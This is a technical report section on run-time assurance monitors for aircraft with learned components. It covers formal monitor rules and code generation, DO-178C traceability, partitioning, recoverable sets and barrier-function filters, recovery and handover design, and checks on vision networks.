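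Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, can express the requirement in one line:

□ (used → ◆[0, 10 s] validated)

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond means "at some moment during the stated period up to now". So whenever the avoidance system uses a track, a validation must have succeeded within the last ten seconds.

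Torens and colleagues write their rules in RTLola, a language that treats data as streams of values arriving over time. With shortened names, their version of the ten-second rule is:

```
output recent @10s := check_time.aggregate(over: 10s, using: count) >= 1
trigger ¬recent
```

Every ten seconds, the monitor counts the validity checks whose time stamps arrived during the previous ten seconds. If there were none, it raises an alarm.

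This is weaker than the temporal-logic rule. Suppose the checks take place 1 second and 19 seconds after the start. The monitor finds the first check when it runs at 10 seconds and the second when it runs at 20 seconds, so it raises no alarm over the 18-second gap, during which two aircraft could close three nautical miles. If the rule ran every second and covered the previous nine seconds, the alarm would come at most ten seconds after the last check, but there would also be alarms for some gaps of nine to ten seconds, which the requirement allows. The rule also counts checks, so it relies on other software to send a time stamp only when a check succeeds.

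### From the rule to code

A monitor must never run out of memory or miss a deadline, and a restricted language makes both failures easier to rule out. The improved ten-second rule needs nine counters, one for each second it looks back. Each second, the program discards the oldest counter and starts a new one. The counters use 36 bytes in total, at four bytes each, however many messages arrive.

RTLola's compiler analyzes the whole set of rules before the aircraft flies. It lists the dependencies between streams, rejects any rule whose current value depends on itself, and calculates how many past values each stream must keep. It sorts the streams into layers so that every calculation uses results that already exist. For a check on bearing errors, the monitor calculates the range in layer 2, the error in layer 3, the comparison in layer 4 and the alarm in layer 5. Each of these streams keeps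 a single value. The compiler then generates a program in the Rust language that evaluates the layers in order, with comments that link each piece of code to its rule.

Torens and colleagues report these memory bounds but no worst-case run time. Because the order is fixed, an engineer can calculate one by adding up the longest time each stream takes on the chosen processor. For example, a monitor with 40 streams of at most 5 microseconds each would need at most 200 microseconds per cycle. The sum is only valid if other programs on the same chip cannot slow the monitor down.

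### Applying DO-178C to the monitor

Torens and colleagues fit the monitor into DO-178C's chain of requirements and code. They keep the high-level requirements in plain language, treat the RTLola rules as the more detailed, low-level requirements, and generate the code from those rules. The compiler copies each requirement's identifier into the corresponding code, so the monitor's code can be traced to its requirements, unlike a neural network's weights.

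The study gives a reason why the method could meet each of 16 objectives in the standard. Some of the reasons are strong. For example, each rule in a formal language has a single meaning, which helps show that the low-level requirements are unambiguous. But for six objectives, including the one that the code complies with the low-level requirements, the reason is that the compiler produces the code automatically, which depends on the compiler being correct.

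DO-178C handles such cases through tool qualification, which a companion standard, DO-330, sets out in five levels. A code generator falls under the strictest criterion because its output flies on the aircraft and the tool could introduce an error into it. Torens and colleagues leave tool qualification to future work. They take the traditional route, in which people review and test the generated code and the developer claims no credit for the generator. Their study also omits the logic that decides when to switch, so it covers only part of the assured software that an F3269 system needs.

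One of the study's own listings shows why review matters. The allowed bearing error depends on the range *R* and on a combined position error *E* of about 0.2 nautical miles:

bearing error = arctan(E / (R − E))

At a range of 14 nautical miles this gives 0.8 degrees, and at 2 nautical miles it gives 6.3 degrees, both of which match the limits in DO-365. The printed line of Rust that should calculate this value instead divides *E* by *R* and then subtracts the arctangent of *E*. At 14 nautical miles, with distances in metres, the printed code gives about −1.55 radians instead of 0.0145. The comment above the line has the right formula, so a careful reviewer could find the mistake. It may have been introduced when the listing was prepared, but automatic compilation is not evidence that code is correct until someone has shown that the compiler is correct.

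The rules can also be wrong, and even a perfect compiler would reproduce the error. In the same study, the rule for bearing errors has its comparison reversed, so it would raise an alarm when the error is within the limit. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, contains a second example. It applies R2U2, a monitoring system that uses temporal logic, to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway while taxiing. The paper describes an alarm for a heading error that stays large for more than ten seconds. However, the formula requires that, at every moment, the error be above 10 degrees until it drops to 8 degrees or less. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so the formula, read literally, raises an alarm at once.

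Both kinds of mistake are easier to find in a few lines of logic than in hundreds of lines of hand-written code, and tests derived from the plain-language requirements should expose them. To deal with errors in the compiler, a developer can either qualify the tool or prove, for each generated monitor, that the code and the rules give matching outputs for matching inputs at every step. Computer scientists call this relation a bisimulation, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) applies it to run-time monitors. Such a proof would catch the faulty Rust line but not the reversed comparison.

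### Keeping faults away from the monitor

A correct monitor is no use if the learned component can overwrite its memory or take up all its processor time. Neural networks usually run on large operating systems and third-party libraries that were not designed for safety-critical use. The simplest protection is to run the monitor on a separate computer with its own processor and memory. This adds weight, volume and power consumption, which matter most on small drones.

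The alternative is partitioning, which divides one computer into compartments that cannot interfere with each other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built this way on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, creates two compartments. One holds the neural network and Linux, and the other holds the monitor, the simple backup controller, and the software that reads the sensors and moves the actuators.

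The hypervisor then protects the monitor from a faulty network in several ways. It gives each compartment its own memory, so a stray write by the network cannot reach the monitor's data. It can also give each compartment its own processor cores, so a network stuck in an endless loop uses up only its own time. Less obviously, a network that moves large amounts of data to and from memory can slow every other program on the chip. The hypervisor therefore divides up the cache, a small store of fast memory, and reserves a share of the memory bandwidth for each compartment. Without these measures, the worst-case run time of 200 microseconds in the example above would not hold.

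The network has no direct access to the actuators. Its commands reach the safe compartment as messages, and the monitor can ignore them. If a command arrives late, the safe compartment can treat the delay as a failure and switch to the backup controller.

Nesti and colleagues tested this on a laboratory pendulum and a small ground rover, where the backup prevented failures that the network would have caused. Neither test involved aircraft certification, but partitioning is already familiar in aerospace. The researchers list earlier uses in drones, in spacecraft and in an operating system based on ARINC 653, the avionics standard for partitioning. ASTM lists partitioning as a best practice, something a designer "should" do, rather than a requirement, which is surprising given how much depends on this separation.

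Partitioning still leaves some shared weaknesses, including the hypervisor itself, which therefore needs as much assurance as the monitor. Separate computers remove that weakness, but they may still share a power supply or a sensor, and a false reading can cause errors in both. Installing the same monitor twice does not help either. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work in critical industries, the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

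### When the monitor becomes complicated too

A common objection to this approach is that a complex function needs a complex monitor, which would only move the certification problem from the network to the monitor. Work by He and colleagues lends this some support, since they consider simple thresholds insufficient in most cases. It also shows that even a simple-looking threshold can require a lot of analysis. In simulated taxi runs from various starting positions, the network broke a limit of 30 feet from the centreline almost every time, a limit of 40 feet about half the time and a limit of 50 feet never. They used a statistical model of many runs to find where the aircraft could start and still stay within a given limit. The check in flight is a single comparison, but the reliability of its threshold depends on the simulator and the statistical model.

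Designers reply that the monitor should check the result, not the reasoning behind it. ASTM's example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The unassured function is the pilot, whose decisions no software could verify. The monitor instead tracks the aircraft's position and motion relative to the terrain, and takes control only when a collision is imminent. Its complexity depends on the terrain and the aircraft's dynamics, and would be the same if a neural network were flying.

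In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) extend this reply to systems with much larger models. They advise engineers to make such a model state its conclusions in an explicit form, such as a list of objects with positions and uncertainties, and to apply formal checks to that list and to the resulting actions. They present this as a research agenda and do not test the method. They also concede that errors in perception carry over into the list, so a monitor could approve an action that is safe according to the list but unsafe in reality.

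Another way to keep a monitor simple is to split it into several small ones, each with one rule. The difficulty then moves to the arbitrator that resolves conflicts between them, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on that problem. Written guidance on simplicity has also weakened. The 2017 edition of F3269 included an instruction to minimize the complexity of the recovery function's commands, which the main text of the 2021 edition omits.

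The designers' reply works best when a separate, assured sensor can measure the dangerous quantity, such as height above the ground or distance to another aircraft. It works less well for the taxiing network if the monitor has to rely on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If the aircraft is 50 feet to one side and the network's estimate is zero, a limit on that estimate will not trigger. The monitor needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation, that is accurate enough to show that the aircraft is leaving the runway. Where no such source exists, the monitor has to interpret the camera image itself, and the objection holds.

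## When the monitor must take over, and what takes control

The monitor's trigger threshold lies inside the safety limits because an aircraft cannot stop or turn instantly. To decide how far inside, the designer uses two sets of states. A state is the list of numbers that describes the aircraft at one moment, such as its position, speed and attitude. The safe set contains every state that is within the limits now. The recoverable set is the smaller part of the safe set from which the recovery function can keep the aircraft within the limits from then on. The monitor has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, because beyond it a violation may be unavoidable.

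Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres from the leader of its formation. An aircraft slightly more than 30 metres away is within the limit, but it cannot avoid breaking it if it is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. They call this report's safe set the "constraint set" and its recoverable set the "safe set", so readers comparing papers need to check which meaning applies.

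The size of the recoverable set depends on the recovery function as well as on the aircraft. An aircraft descending at 30 m/s needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 metres to level off if it accelerates upward at 8 m/s², and 90 metres if it does so at 5 m/s². If the aircraft can manage 8 m/s² but its recovery function uses only 5, then at 70 metres above the minimum height a skilled pilot could still level off in time but the recovery function could not, so the monitor must treat that state as unrecoverable. A gentle, simple recovery function can therefore recover the aircraft from only some of the states in what control engineers call the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one available command could save the aircraft.

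### The switching rule

Let *x* be the current state, *u* the command that the learned component requests, and *F* a model that predicts the state after the next decision interval. Let *R* be the recoverable set and *r*(*x*) the recovery function's command. The rule is then

command sent = *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, and *r*(*x*) otherwise

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) uses almost this form. The monitor tests the predicted state because a monitor that tested only the present state could approve a command that takes the aircraft out of *R* before the next check.

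If the aircraft starts inside *R*, the rule keeps it there. When the monitor accepts a command, the next state is also inside *R*, because the monitor has just checked it. When the monitor rejects a command, the recovery function takes over from a state inside *R* and, by the definition of the set, keeps the aircraft there. The same reasoning applies at every later decision. This reasoning requires no information about the learned component, but it does require *F* to be accurate and the measured state to be correct.

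### A descent towards a minimum height

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a floor and is descending at 30 m/s. The recovery function accelerates it upward at 5 m/s². The total delay is 0.5 seconds, from the moment the aircraft crosses the trigger height to the moment it starts to pull up. This covers the sensor, the wait for the next check, the calculation, the switch and the control surfaces. The height lost is

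30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 5) = 15 + 90 = 105 metres

If the altitude reading can be wrong by 10 metres, the trigger must be 115 metres above the floor. For a descent rate *v*, delay *d*, upward acceleration *a* and altitude error *e*, the trigger height is

*vd* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

The calculation assumes that the descent rate stays constant during the delay. If the learned component increases the descent rate by 2 m/s² during that half second, the aircraft reaches 31 m/s and loses about 111 metres instead of 105. The extra loss uses up more than half of the allowance for altitude error. An output limit on how sharply the component may steepen a descent would bound this loss, so the command limits and the trigger height have to be worked out together.

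A delay of 1.5 seconds raises the trigger to 145 metres, which can cause a spurious takeover when the learned component is working correctly. Suppose the component starts a normal level-off 130 metres above the floor, also at 5 m/s². The aircraft would reach level flight at 40 metres, well within the limit. With the trigger at 115 metres, the monitor does not interfere, because by the time the aircraft gets that low it has slowed to about 27 m/s and the trigger has dropped to 99 metres. With the trigger at 145 metres, the monitor takes control before the component has begun to level off.

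A monitor that takes over too early can be a nuisance to pilots. The developers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system relied on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers concluded an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example, a monitor designed for a delay of 1.5 seconds that usually needs only 0.5 would act with 40 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to spare. That is just acceptable to fighter pilots, though airline passengers might judge it differently. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

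### Calculating the recoverable set beforehand

In the example, ignoring delay and error, the recoverable set fits in one line. If *z* is the height above the floor, the aircraft can recover whenever

*h* = *z* − *v*²/10 ≥ 0

In flight the monitor only has to evaluate *h*, which takes almost no computing time. But someone must first find the formula and prove it correct, which soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A table for an aircraft model with eight state variables, each divided into 100 steps, would have 10¹⁶ entries. Approximate methods exist, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that they can greatly underestimate the set, which causes earlier takeovers. Even a simple condition is easy to get wrong. One worked example in their tutorial reverses the inequality, so the backup would fly the aircraft in safe conditions and release it near the limit, though the tutorial's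 explanation and algorithms have the inequality the right way round.

Baheri, Ren and colleagues propose more manageable tables in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022). Before flight, they calculate how far the aircraft could move in a given time, typically 5 to 20 seconds, for each range of speed and acceleration, rather than where it can recover. In flight, the monitor looks up the movement for the aircraft's current speed and acceleration and adds it to the current position. Because the tables hold only changes in position, they can be used at any location.

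The predicted range widens quickly, however. If the descent rate is between 28 and 32 m/s and the vertical acceleration is within 1 m/s² of zero, the aircraft will lose between 127.5 and 172.5 metres in five seconds, and between 230 and 370 metres in ten. Predicting further ahead gives more warning but causes more false alarms. The tables do not show whether the aircraft can still recover, so the designer has to make the predictions cover at least the time a recovery takes. This is a position paper that sets out a plan, and it excludes aircraft whose movements nobody can predict or control.

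### Predicting the backup manoeuvre in flight

The monitor can avoid calculating the whole set by checking one state at a time. Before accepting a command, it predicts the state the command would lead to and simulates the recovery manoeuvre from there. It accepts the command if the simulated aircraft stays within the limits and finishes in a "backup set", a small collection of states that the designer has shown to be safe indefinitely. For a drone that can hover, the backup set could be a standstill in clear air. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so designers often use a circular holding pattern.

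Without the condition on the final state, the monitor could approve a ten-second manoeuvre that avoids one hill and ends two seconds short of the next. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, which is useful because prediction errors tend to grow with the simulation's length. The simulation checks only separate points along the path. An aircraft flying at 100 m/s covers 50 metres between points half a second apart, so the path could pass through a radio mast between two points. The designer can use closer points or add a margin around each obstacle.

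Hobbs and colleagues point out that, with this method, the program that proposes escape paths does not have to be trustworthy and could even be a neural network. Once the monitor has approved one complete path, the aircraft can keep it in reserve while the program looks for a better one. If the program finds nothing acceptable, the aircraft follows the stored path. ASTM's practice is stricter and requires an assured recovery function. The difference is narrower in practice, because the software that checks, stores and follows the path still needs full assurance.

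### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

A switch changes nothing until the last moment and then changes everything. A safety filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. It uses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge, and it limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. With the common choice α(*h*) = γ*h*, the value of *h* can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, so it never becomes negative. If the aircraft's motion follows the model d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes what happens without any command and *g* the effect of the command, the inequality becomes

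∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The filter then sends the command closest to the requested one that satisfies this inequality. In the descent example, *h* is *z* − *v*²/10 and *u* is the upward acceleration, which cannot exceed 5 m/s². The inequality works out as

*u* ≥ 5(1 − γ*h*/*v*)

With γ = 0.5 per second and a steady descent at 30 m/s, the filter does nothing until the aircraft is 150 metres above the floor. If the aircraft is still descending at that rate, it needs an upward acceleration of at least 2.5 m/s² at 120 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 90 metres. Doubling γ lowers the first intervention to 120 metres but makes the response sharper. These figures ignore delay and altitude error, so the designer would add height for both, as before.

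Choosing *h* is the difficult part. Height above the floor does not work on its own, because its rate of change is the descent rate, which no command can alter instantly, so the inequality would not restrict *u*. The *v*² term solves this. The designer must also show that some command the aircraft can carry out always satisfies the inequality. Here *u* = 5 always does. In general, proving this requires finding a suitable recoverable set first, so barrier functions do not remove the problem that makes precomputed sets hard.

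Hobbs and colleagues simulated switching and barrier filters on a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, with ten decisions per second. All the filters kept the vehicle within similar bounds, and the barrier filters were slightly more cautious.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a related method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their filter simulates a backup manoeuvre to find out how far the aircraft is from the edge, then mixes the two commands:

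command sent = (1 − λ)*u* + λ*r*(*x*), where λ = exp(−β max(0, *h*))

With β set to 0.05 per metre, for example, the backup would have a weight of 5% when *h* is 60 metres, 61% at 10 metres and 100% at the edge. This weighting avoids calculating derivatives of *h*, which is slow for a model with many variables. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The developers report success in all 14 test scenarios.

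A human pilot supplied the unsafe commands in these flights. In principle the source makes no difference, but the proof assumes that the requested command does not jump when the state changes slightly. A learned component that chooses among a few fixed manoeuvres could violate that assumption.

### What the guarantees assume about the aircraft

| Method | Work done in flight | What the guarantee assumes |
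|---|---|---|
| Precomputed set | A comparison or table lookup | The aircraft and its surroundings match those used in the calculation on the ground |
| Prediction of a backup manoeuvre | A simulation before each decision | The simulation is accurate for the whole manoeuvre, which ends in a state known to be safe |
| Control barrier function | Usually a small optimization problem | The model gives the correct rate of change of *h*, and an available command always satisfies the inequality |

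All three depend on a model, and the VISTA flights show how a model can fall short. Singletary and colleagues modeled the aircraft as a single point, with its roll and load factor (the g-force on the pilot) responding to commands after a simple lag. In that model, the load factor cannot overshoot the command, so capping the command at 4 g should have kept the load factor within 4 g. On the real aircraft, the load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. The overshoot was harmless in those flights, but it would have broken a limit set with no safety margin.

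Their model also leaves out wind. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from a geofence, the boundary of the airspace the aircraft may use. The radius of such a turn is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is the speed, φ the bank angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, and the aircraft takes 18.5 seconds to turn from facing the fence to flying parallel to it. A 20 m/s wind towards the fence would carry it 370 metres closer in that time.

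The usual remedy is to prove safety for every value within a stated range instead of for a single value. If ice or extra weight could reduce the upward acceleration in the descent example from 5 to 4 m/s², the designer uses 4, and the height needed to level off rises from 90 to 112.5 metres. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this idea to the backup set and proves, for one model of an aircraft, that the backup controller stays inside the set for all parameter values in a given range. The proof holds only if the true values lie within that range, and a wider range makes the monitor take over earlier.

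### Choosing a recovery function

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a recovery function may perform worse than the learned component, but it has to work wherever the component operates. A predefined climb suits dangers from below and is easy to verify and easy for pilots to understand, but it can take the aircraft into other traffic. If the aircraft has several manoeuvres available, such as a climb and a turn to either side, the monitor can wait until only one would still work and start it just before it too would fail. This reduces spurious takeovers, but there are more manoeuvres to verify.

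An aircraft can gain time by holding in a circle. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) uses this recovery for a simulated aircraft near a geofence, and places the circle so that all of it fits inside the geofence. But a hold is safe only as long as the fuel or battery lasts. The aircraft could then divert along a route checked before departure, such as the contingency routes that the avionics company Thales stores on board, or land at a site within reach.

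For some drones, the last resort is to end the flight deliberately. DLR studied this for ALAADy, a concept for carrying cargo at low altitude over unpopulated land. If the aircraft violates its geofence, the run-time assurance system terminates the flight to keep the aircraft from reaching a populated area. The boundary has to allow for the distance the aircraft travels as it falls, which is about 180 metres for an aircraft flying at 40 m/s at a height of 100 metres, ignoring air resistance. Termination is simple and reliable, but it is acceptable only where nobody is on board and few people are below.

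Recovery functions can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may climb straight ahead through the fence. Hobbs and colleagues say that an integrated system could choose a climbing turn or a similar manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

### The last seconds of a landing

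A rule that keeps the aircraft above a minimum height would prevent every landing, so the designer has to suspend or replace it for landing. The requirements for the F-16's ground-collision system forbid it to activate during landings. This avoids harmful interference, but it leaves the aircraft without that protection when it is closest to the ground.

The usual recovery from a bad approach is a go-around, in which the aircraft adds power and climbs away. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 3.5 m/s and, after a delay of 0.5 seconds, can accelerate upward at 2 m/s². It loses 3.5 × 0.5 + 3.5²/(2 × 2) = 4.8 metres before it starts to climb. If the engines need three seconds to respond, it loses 13.6 metres. Below that height, the wheels may touch the ground even if the monitor triggers a go-around. A brief touch is tolerable if the aircraft is over the runway and pointing along it, but not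 if the learned component has steered it towards the grass.

The monitor needs a commitment height, above which it can still trigger a go-around. Before the aircraft descends past that height, the monitor has to confirm that the position, speed and alignment are good enough to land. This check doesn't help if the learned component first fails below the commitment height.

A "reversionary" controller, which takes over and finishes the task, can cover that gap. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from a recovery controller, which deals with an emergency and then hands control back. A conventional automatic landing system that follows radio beams could serve as a reversionary controller, but only at airports with suitable beams, where the learned component isn't needed. Aircraft landing at other airports, where a camera would be most useful, would not have this fallback.

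ASTM's coverage rule would keep the learned component out of such a gap. The runway detector's sample operational design domain did this by ending 500 metres before the runway, so at 35 m/s the pilot or another system would fly the last 14 seconds or so. A learned component that must land the aircraft by itself cannot stop early, so its developer would have to provide either a second way to land or direct evidence that the component is reliable in those seconds.

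### Handing control to a pilot

Handing control to a pilot is an attractive recovery function because a pilot can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. Many experimental programmes work this way. Nagarajan and colleagues include an example from their co-author Suresh Kannan, whose experimental aircraft flew for two decades with a neural network in its flight controls and a safety pilot ready to take over.

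The difficulty with handing control to the pilot is response time. In the descent example, this time is part of the delay, and every second of delay adds 30 metres to the trigger height. If the pilot needs five seconds to respond, the trigger height rises from 115 to 250 metres, and if the pilot needs ten, it rises to 400. At those heights, the monitor would call on the pilot during many normal descents.

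The 1995 study offers some evidence on pilots' timing, but it measured when they chose to pull up from a dive they had started themselves, with their hands on the controls. It did not measure how long pilots need to take over after an hour of watching an automatic system work well, when they must first notice the alarm and understand what is wrong. A safety case that relies on a handover needs measurements from pilots in that position. The MCAS accidents showed the danger of assuming that crews will respond in a way they may not. Sometimes a pilot cannot respond at all. In May 2016, an F-16 student lost consciousness in a turn and reacted neither to the cockpit warnings nor to his instructor's radio calls, and the automatic system recovered the aircraft.

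It is therefore safer to have the pilot step in after an automatic recovery than in place of one. Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed a design like this to the ASTM practice. If its learning autopilot commands an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery function acts first. The pilot is a second backup, and can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls directly. The automatic recovery only has to keep the aircraft safe until the pilot can respond, and the pilot's response time no longer determines the trigger height.

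### Giving control back

After a recovery, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the learned component. Under the simplest rule, which engineers call an unlatched design, it returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the trigger threshold. In the descent example, suppose the recovery starts at 115 metres and takes effect at once. After 0.1 seconds, the descent rate has dropped to 29.5 m/s and the trigger height to 111.8 metres, so the aircraft, at 112.0 metres, is just above the trigger height. The monitor returns control, the learned component continues to descend, and the monitor takes over again almost immediately.

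This rapid switching, or "chatter", wears out actuators and can jolt the passengers. A designer can prevent it with a gap between the two thresholds, for example by returning control only when the aircraft is 50 metres above the trigger height and no longer descending. A latched design keeps the recovery active until a separate condition holds, such as a clear path ahead, the end of a fixed time or a person's decision. Barrier filters avoid the abrupt switch but can still cause oscillation. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, one of the three filters compared on a simulated aircraft made the roll angle swing back and forth sharply.

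A gap between thresholds does not help if the component is still faulty. The component may put the aircraft into another dive each time it regains control, and something could go wrong in each recovery. The monitor can count takeovers and lock the component out after the second or third, though a low limit would let a few spurious takeovers disable a healthy component. Before returning control, the monitor should also check that the aircraft is within the operational design domain, because a sharp recovery turn could leave it banked more steeply than the domain allows.

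## Monitoring learned vision systems in flight

A monitor can judge a command by predicting where it will take the aircraft. But a learned vision system supplies an estimate, such as "the runway is 2 km ahead and 40 metres to the left", and the aircraft's speed and attitude do not show whether that is true. To check it, the monitor needs a second source of information about the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer vision often has no straightforward alternative to a neural network for providing such a source.

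Engineers therefore rely on partial checks. Some test the network's answer by comparing it with data from other sensors or a map, or with earlier answers and the aircraft's motion. Others mostly test the circumstances in which the network gave its answer, either by checking whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain (ODD) or by estimating from the image and the network's behaviour how far to trust the answer.

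### Comparison with other sensors or a map

The simplest check compares the camera's position estimate with one calculated from satellite navigation and the surveyed coordinates of the runway. Software raises an alarm if the difference is too large for normal errors to explain. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 metres for the camera and 5 metres for the satellite receiver. The difference then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 metres, so an alarm limit of three standard deviations is 34 metres. With Gaussian errors, 0.27% of comparisons would cause a false alarm, or about ten an hour at one independent comparison per second.

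The same limit is too loose to catch some dangerous errors. If the camera's estimate is 25 metres off, which is enough to miss a runway 30 metres wide, a single comparison fails to detect the error nearly four times in five. Repeating the comparison helps only if the random errors change from one second to the next, but satellite errors often drift slowly.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, mention a design of this kind in TaxiNet, the Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration, which used position and inertial sensors alongside computer vision to detect large deviations from the centreline. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, consider vision especially promising where satellite signals are degraded or absent, but in those conditions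 a comparison with satellite positioning is also unreliable or unavailable. The vision system's output could still be compared with a map, which needs no signal but can be out of date.

### Consistency over time and with the aircraft's motion

Without a second sensor, the monitor can still check whether successive reports are consistent. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann apply this check to a simulated drone that taxis along a runway. A network estimates the drone's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands. The monitor extends the R2U2 monitor from their earlier work with Yu, reading its inputs once a second and evaluating 28 rules.

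Several of the rules concern changes in the network's output. The estimates should not jump, and they should not stay constant for long, because that could mean the network has frozen. If the drone is well to the right of the centreline, it should not keep pointing right for more than ten seconds. A frequency analysis checks for weaving and vibration.

The aircraft's speed and heading limit how much its distance from the centreline can change between reports. At 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees, the drone moves sideways by 0.87 metres in a second. If the reported distance from the centreline changes by 4 metres in that time, at least one of the two reports is wrong. Like the limit on jumps in a reported runway position, this check misses steady errors, so a network that always places the centreline 3 metres too far left causes no alarm. A drone that tracks the centreline perfectly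 could cause a false alarm, because its constant estimates look like those of a frozen network.

He and Schumann tolerate short violations to avoid too many false alarms, but this slows the monitor's response. At the speed and heading above, the drone would move almost 9 metres towards the runway's edge before the ten-second rule triggered. The monitor uses satellite navigation data only for the starting position and the speed along the runway. It relies on the network for the current distance from the centreline.

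### Checking the operating conditions in flight

An ODD monitor is the easiest of these to certify, because it compares ordinary measurements with written limits. The German Aerospace Center's drone, which looked for people on its landing spot, had a monitor that compared altitude, speed and camera angle with the ranges in the ODD and checked the drone's position against a geofence. The size of a person in the image depends on height above the ground, but satellite navigation gives height above an idealized model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracted the terrain height in a stored map.

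The team made 12 flights in October 2022, using mannequins instead of people, and deliberately broke the ODD's limits on six of them. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random 587, which contained 684 mannequins. Across all flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, these figures were 87% and 96%. The improvement is large partly because half the flights broke the limits, and it would probably be smaller in normal service.

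The detector still missed about one mannequin in eight within the ODD. A drone can take many pictures while hovering over its landing spot, but this helps only if the detector misses different people in different pictures. In these tests, the monitor marked untrustworthy results on the video that a ground operator watched. It was not yet connected to the autopilot.

He and Schumann chose some of their limits by experiment. Each simulated taxi run took about three minutes, so their analysis tool used earlier results to choose the next starting conditions, concentrating on the boundary between success and failure. The network had trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It worked acceptably in the morning and better around noon, but its performance dropped after 2 p.m., when the drone's shadow fell across the runway. Their rule allows operation from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., which includes half an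 hour of the decline.

The time of day is also a rough substitute for detecting a shadow. The shadow's position changes with the season and the direction of the runway, so a cutoff time that suits one runway in June may be too late for another in December. On a cloudy afternoon, the cutoff would shut the system down even though there was no shadow.

This monitor can switch to a second network instead of always falling back on conventional software. One network was more accurate to the right of the centreline and the other to the left. The first also performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, so the monitor switches to the second when dirt appears there. Switching could keep the system available for longer. However, the monitor uses a network's output to determine which side of the centreline the drone is on. If the active network's output indicates the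 wrong side, that network can stay in control where it is least accurate. He and Schumann report no rates of missed failures or false alarms for the monitor.

### Detecting unusual images

On its last flight, the German drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with its camera pointing straight down, well within its ODD. But the team had stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The flight measurements could not reveal the blur, so the monitor also had to examine the image.

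Out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input differs from the training data. Torens and colleagues calculated four numbers for each image:

- brightness, the average grey level;
- saturation, the average strength of the colours;
- entropy, which is low if most pixels have similar grey levels and high if many levels are equally common;
- edges, the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply.

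The monitor checks four numbers for each image. The cut-off for each number comes from a curve fitted to its values in the training images, and marks where there were too few examples to trust the network. If each cut-off excludes 1% of normal images and the four numbers are independent, the monitor rejects 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of normal images.

Separate limits on each image property miss unusual combinations. Suppose bright training images nearly always have many edges, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average but has 1.5 standard deviations fewer edges would pass both limits. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues also use, accounts for the correlation. By this measure, the image is 6.7 units from the average, compared with 2.1 if brightness and edges were unrelated.

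The tape barely changed the brightness, saturation or entropy, but the edge measure detected it easily. That measure never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 in the other flights. The test covered only one artificial fault, so it is weak evidence that the measure would detect subtler ones.

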